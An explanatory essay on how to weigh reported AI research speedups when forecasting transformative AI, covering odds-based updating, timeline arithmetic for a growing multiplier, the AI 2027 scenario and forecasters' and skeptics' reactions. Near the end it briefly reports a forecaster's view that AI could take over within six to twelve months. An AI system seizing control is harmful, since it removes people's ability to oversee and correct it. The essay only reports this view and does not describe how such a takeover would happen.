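A forecaster using this evidence needs to estimate how likely it is that the speedup is real and how much sooner transformative AI would arrive if it is. A large reported speedup can be weak evidence of a real one, and a real speedup can bring the date forward by a few months or by many years.

### How far a report should move a belief

A reported speedup is evidence of a real one only to the extent that a real speedup would make the report more likely. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI has made a lab's researchers several times as productive. The lab then publishes a survey in which staff report a 4x gain. The forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance of occurring if there was such a gain and a 30% chance if there wasn't, since staff might have misjudged their speed or read a vague question generously. The survey result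 is therefore twice as likely if the speedup is real.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the first number.

| Evidence | How many times likelier if the speedup is real | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A survey reporting 4x | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| An independent measurement | 5 | 10 to 4 | 71% |

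These numbers are invented, but the method applies to any report. The size of the claimed speedup matters less than how easily staff could have claimed it by mistake. If they would report 12x whether or not the gain was real, their answer should not change the forecast.

The last row also assumes that the measurement is independent of the survey. If the evaluators relied partly on interviews with the same staff, the forecaster would be counting some of the evidence twice. Their result might then be only twice as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't, and the probability would rise to 50% instead of 71%.

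A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a high survey result must also lower it after a modest one. With the same invented numbers, a survey that did not show a 4x gain would lower the estimate from 20% to 12.5%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls people's reactions to recent evidence "suspiciously asymmetric".

A forecast that already includes a speedup should not change when that speedup is measured. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were already using coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to predict when AI would automate coding. They estimated how quickly the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling and extended the trend. A new survey result on that trend would have given them no reason to change the date, but METR's finding was far above it. By their estimate, the finding meant that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times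 as fast, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Mowshowitz, who had already taken the labs' own statements seriously, made only minor changes to his forecast after the same report.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

In a pilot study from August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight of the forecasters had experience of forecasting AI, and their median answer was 20%. The other ten were "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions, and their median answer was 8%.

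Participants also said how various test results would change their estimates. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters' odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5, and the experts' odds would stay almost the same. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people at day-long research engineering tasks, since many participants already thought this would happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical.

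The doubling at Anthropic doesn't settle the pilot's question, because it covers one company over one year and METR measured it with a benchmark index instead of effective compute. But METR compared the recent pace with 2024 and 2025, when progress was probably already faster than in the pilot's baseline years, so the acceleration could be closer to threefold against the older baseline.

The two groups disagreed even more about what a speedup would lead to. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way. The percentages are rough because the study had only 18 participants, and some of their answers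 differed by several orders of magnitude. But the study identifies a disagreement that better measurements of research speed would not resolve.

### What a multiplier does to a date

Suppose transformative AI is six years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace doubles permanently, transformative AI arrives in three years. If the pace starts at twice the old one and keeps doubling every year, it arrives in about 1.6 years. The first year brings about 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the remaining 3.1 years' worth takes only about 7.5 months.

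For a multiplier that grows steadily, the waiting time is

T = d × log₂(1 + D × ln 2 / (m × d))

D is the distance in years at the old pace, m is the multiplier today, and d is the number of years m takes to double. The table also includes a case in which the speedup fades.

| What happens to the multiplier | Six years at the old pace take | Twenty years at the old pace take |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 2x, and the extra speed halves every year | 4.6 years | 18.6 years |
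| Stays at 2x | 3 years | 10 years |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every two years | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every year | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every six months | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |

How fast the multiplier grows matters more than its present size. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3x or 3x. If the multiplier doubles every year, six years' worth of progress takes 2.1 years from a start of 1.3x and 1.3 years from a start of 3x, a difference of less than ten months. By contrast, twenty years' worth of progress takes seven years less if a 2x multiplier doubles every year than if it stays constant.

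This calculation requires the multiplier for overall progress. Dividing six years by the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would give 1.5 years. But by Greenblatt's conversion, even a true 4x gain for researchers makes overall progress only 1.75 times as fast, which shortens six years to 3.4.

### The schedule in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast in which the multiplier grows. It follows a fictional leading lab and gives a software progress multiplier at each stage. It attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms, so the last column counts software as half of overall progress.

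| Date in the scenario | Software progress multiplier | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| January 2027 | 2x with the older model, 3x with the newest | 1.5x to 2x |
| March 2027 | 4x | 2.5x |
| August 2027 | 25x | 13x |
| September 2027 | 50x | About 25x |

For March the scenario itself gives an overall speedup of roughly 2x.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, which they later revised to 75%. AI's contribution to software research was also behind schedule, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

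METR's assessment reversed that judgment for research speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x speedup from AI in November 2026 is five months ahead of the scenario. The table suggests a lead of about two months if software is half of progress, because a 1.7x overall speedup then requires a software multiplier of about 2.4x, which the fictional lab reaches around January 2027. Both comparisons rely on METR's rough judgment that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

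The scenario is still far too optimistic about the length of tasks AI can complete. Naam compared its predictions with company data on real work. At 80% success, the predicted length is 111 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 114 times what Google sees. AI could be speeding up research about as much as the scenario predicted while doing much less of it alone.

Most of the scenario's speed comes from growth in the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) estimates how long people without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. Its central estimates are 4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, another 19 to a vastly superhuman researcher and another 95 to superintelligence, a total of about 118 years. The forecast expects this progress to take about one year because the multiplier rises from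 5 at the first milestone to 25, then 250, then 2,000. If the multiplier stayed at 5, it would take about 24 years.

There is little evidence for the larger multipliers. When Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a superhuman researcher could speed up a lab and multiplied the effects, they got 417x. They considered this too high and chose 25x, based partly on informal surveys. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

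### How forecasters responded

In the Redwood Research essay on Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if researchers at Anthropic were really working as if they were four times as fast, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. His median for "AI R&D parity", a later milestone in automating research, would fall from five years to 2.5.

Faster progress alone can't explain the change for coding. At 1.75 times the old pace, four years of progress would take about 2.3 years, not 1.3. Greenblatt says he would shorten his timelines, almost entirely because a real 4x speedup would mean that today's models were closer to these milestones than he had thought. A speedup can therefore change both the pace and the distance left in the calculation.

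Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Lifland and colleagues derive a speedup of 1.7x from METR's findings, which is well above that range and almost equal to the 1.75x that Greenblatt associated with a true fourfold gain. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's reasoning and accepts METR's estimate therefore has reason to change their timeline substantially, even if they don't believe the staff surveys.

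Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". But she describes her estimate of how much faster researchers now work as very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads her similar use of "naively" as acknowledging that the extrapolation oversimplifies.

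*AI 2027* changed its dates the most visibly. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a lab would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of its forecasters, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

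Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
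| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The method that relies most directly on self-reports gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think it may be too cautious because it assumes steady exponential growth, but also that the self-reports may be too high. The first method doesn't need compounding because it assumes the milestone is close enough to reach at the present pace. Compounding matters more after the milestone.

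The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. Small changes in the assumptions also shift the predicted date, which moved later when the team required its model to match a 1.2x speedup in May as well as 1.7x in November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

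Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he moved his estimate to 2030 at the latest and said it could come in 2027. He cited both METR's report and AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so only part of the change comes from evidence about research speed.

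In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Forecasts like these concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. For example, a lab could automate its research well before AI could do every office job.

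Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed less in their debate than their reputations might suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a forecaster can take an early explosion seriously without expecting one.

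### The skeptics' case

Skeptics can accept that AI has sped up research at Anthropic and still doubt that superintelligence will follow soon. Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress toward automating AI research. Getting from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field might require data from those fields, which faster AI researchers cannot quickly produce. METR's results provide no evidence about that step, so a forecaster who expected progress to stall there has no reason to change that part of the forecast.

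Research judgment could be an obstacle even earlier. AI is easier to train on coding because a computer can check whether a program works, while a research decision may take months to prove right or wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires a scientific advance, which they think would take people about five years without AI.

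They reply that better judgment would be extremely valuable once AI had it. They asked eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company whose researchers were all as good as its best with one whose researchers were all average. The median answer was that research at the first company would go 6.25 times as fast. Choosing better experiments alone accounted for a 3.25-fold difference. The respondents were friends of the authors, and they estimated the value of good judgment, not how soon AI will acquire it.

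Diminishing returns could stop the multiplier from growing. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tests this by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured roughly by the number of researchers. If doubling the effort more than doubles software efficiency, a lab that has fully automated its research can run more than twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and progress accelerates. Progress fades if efficiency less than doubles. The study concludes that returns are probably high enough for acceleration, though it treats the fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle.

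Tadepalli's strongest argument about Anthropic also rests on computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If extra chips caused much of the acceleration, the multiplier can keep growing only while Anthropic keeps adding chips faster than before.

He also doubts that researchers there have become as productive as the doubling seems to require. If AI made them as productive as if they worked seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to giving up frontier AI. He thinks its researchers would reject both trades. OpenAI's staff said they would give up much less, 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. By the same method, this implies an uplift of only 1.3x. This is a good check on very high self-reports,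 but the staff were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the 1.3x excludes any uplift GPT-5.2 already provided. It also comes from a different company.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect better coders to help a lab get more from its limited computing power. They estimate that a team given all of a lab's chips today, instead of a fifth of them, would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because many chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, and the team might work close to five times as fast. The lab could then move its chips to whichever project mattered most at the time. This is plausible, but the whole lab would speed up by much less than five times, since the other teams would have to wait. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall gain at 1.5x to 3x.

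Google DeepMind's recent models are another reason for doubt. If AI tools now largely determined who was ahead, a lab with weaker internal models should have kept falling behind. Tadepalli thought DeepMind had dropped out of the race, but its new Gemini models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He accepts that those two companies may still have better unreleased models. DeepMind could also have caught up through more computing power or better ideas, so its recovery is modest evidence against a runaway lead and doesn't much help show whether AI speeds up all three companies.

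Finally, coding agents may be just another software tool. Earlier tools also made researchers faster, and the old pace of progress already includes those gains, so AI might only continue the trend. A pace well above the old one counts against this view, if METR is right about the cause, but it doesn't rule out a one-time gain that levels off and leaves the multiplier near 2. Even in *AI 2027*, officials can easily dismiss a research speedup of 2x or 3x as the equivalent of good personal assistants.

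Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has debated Cotra, has described evidence that would change his mind. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could dependably plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, he would also change many of his views if AI companies quickly began to trust their systems with a team leader's job, purchasing decisions and large sums of money. Cotra replies that labs may not bother to build a great personal assistant while they concentrate on automating their own research, so outsiders could see little sign of the acceleration until late in the process.
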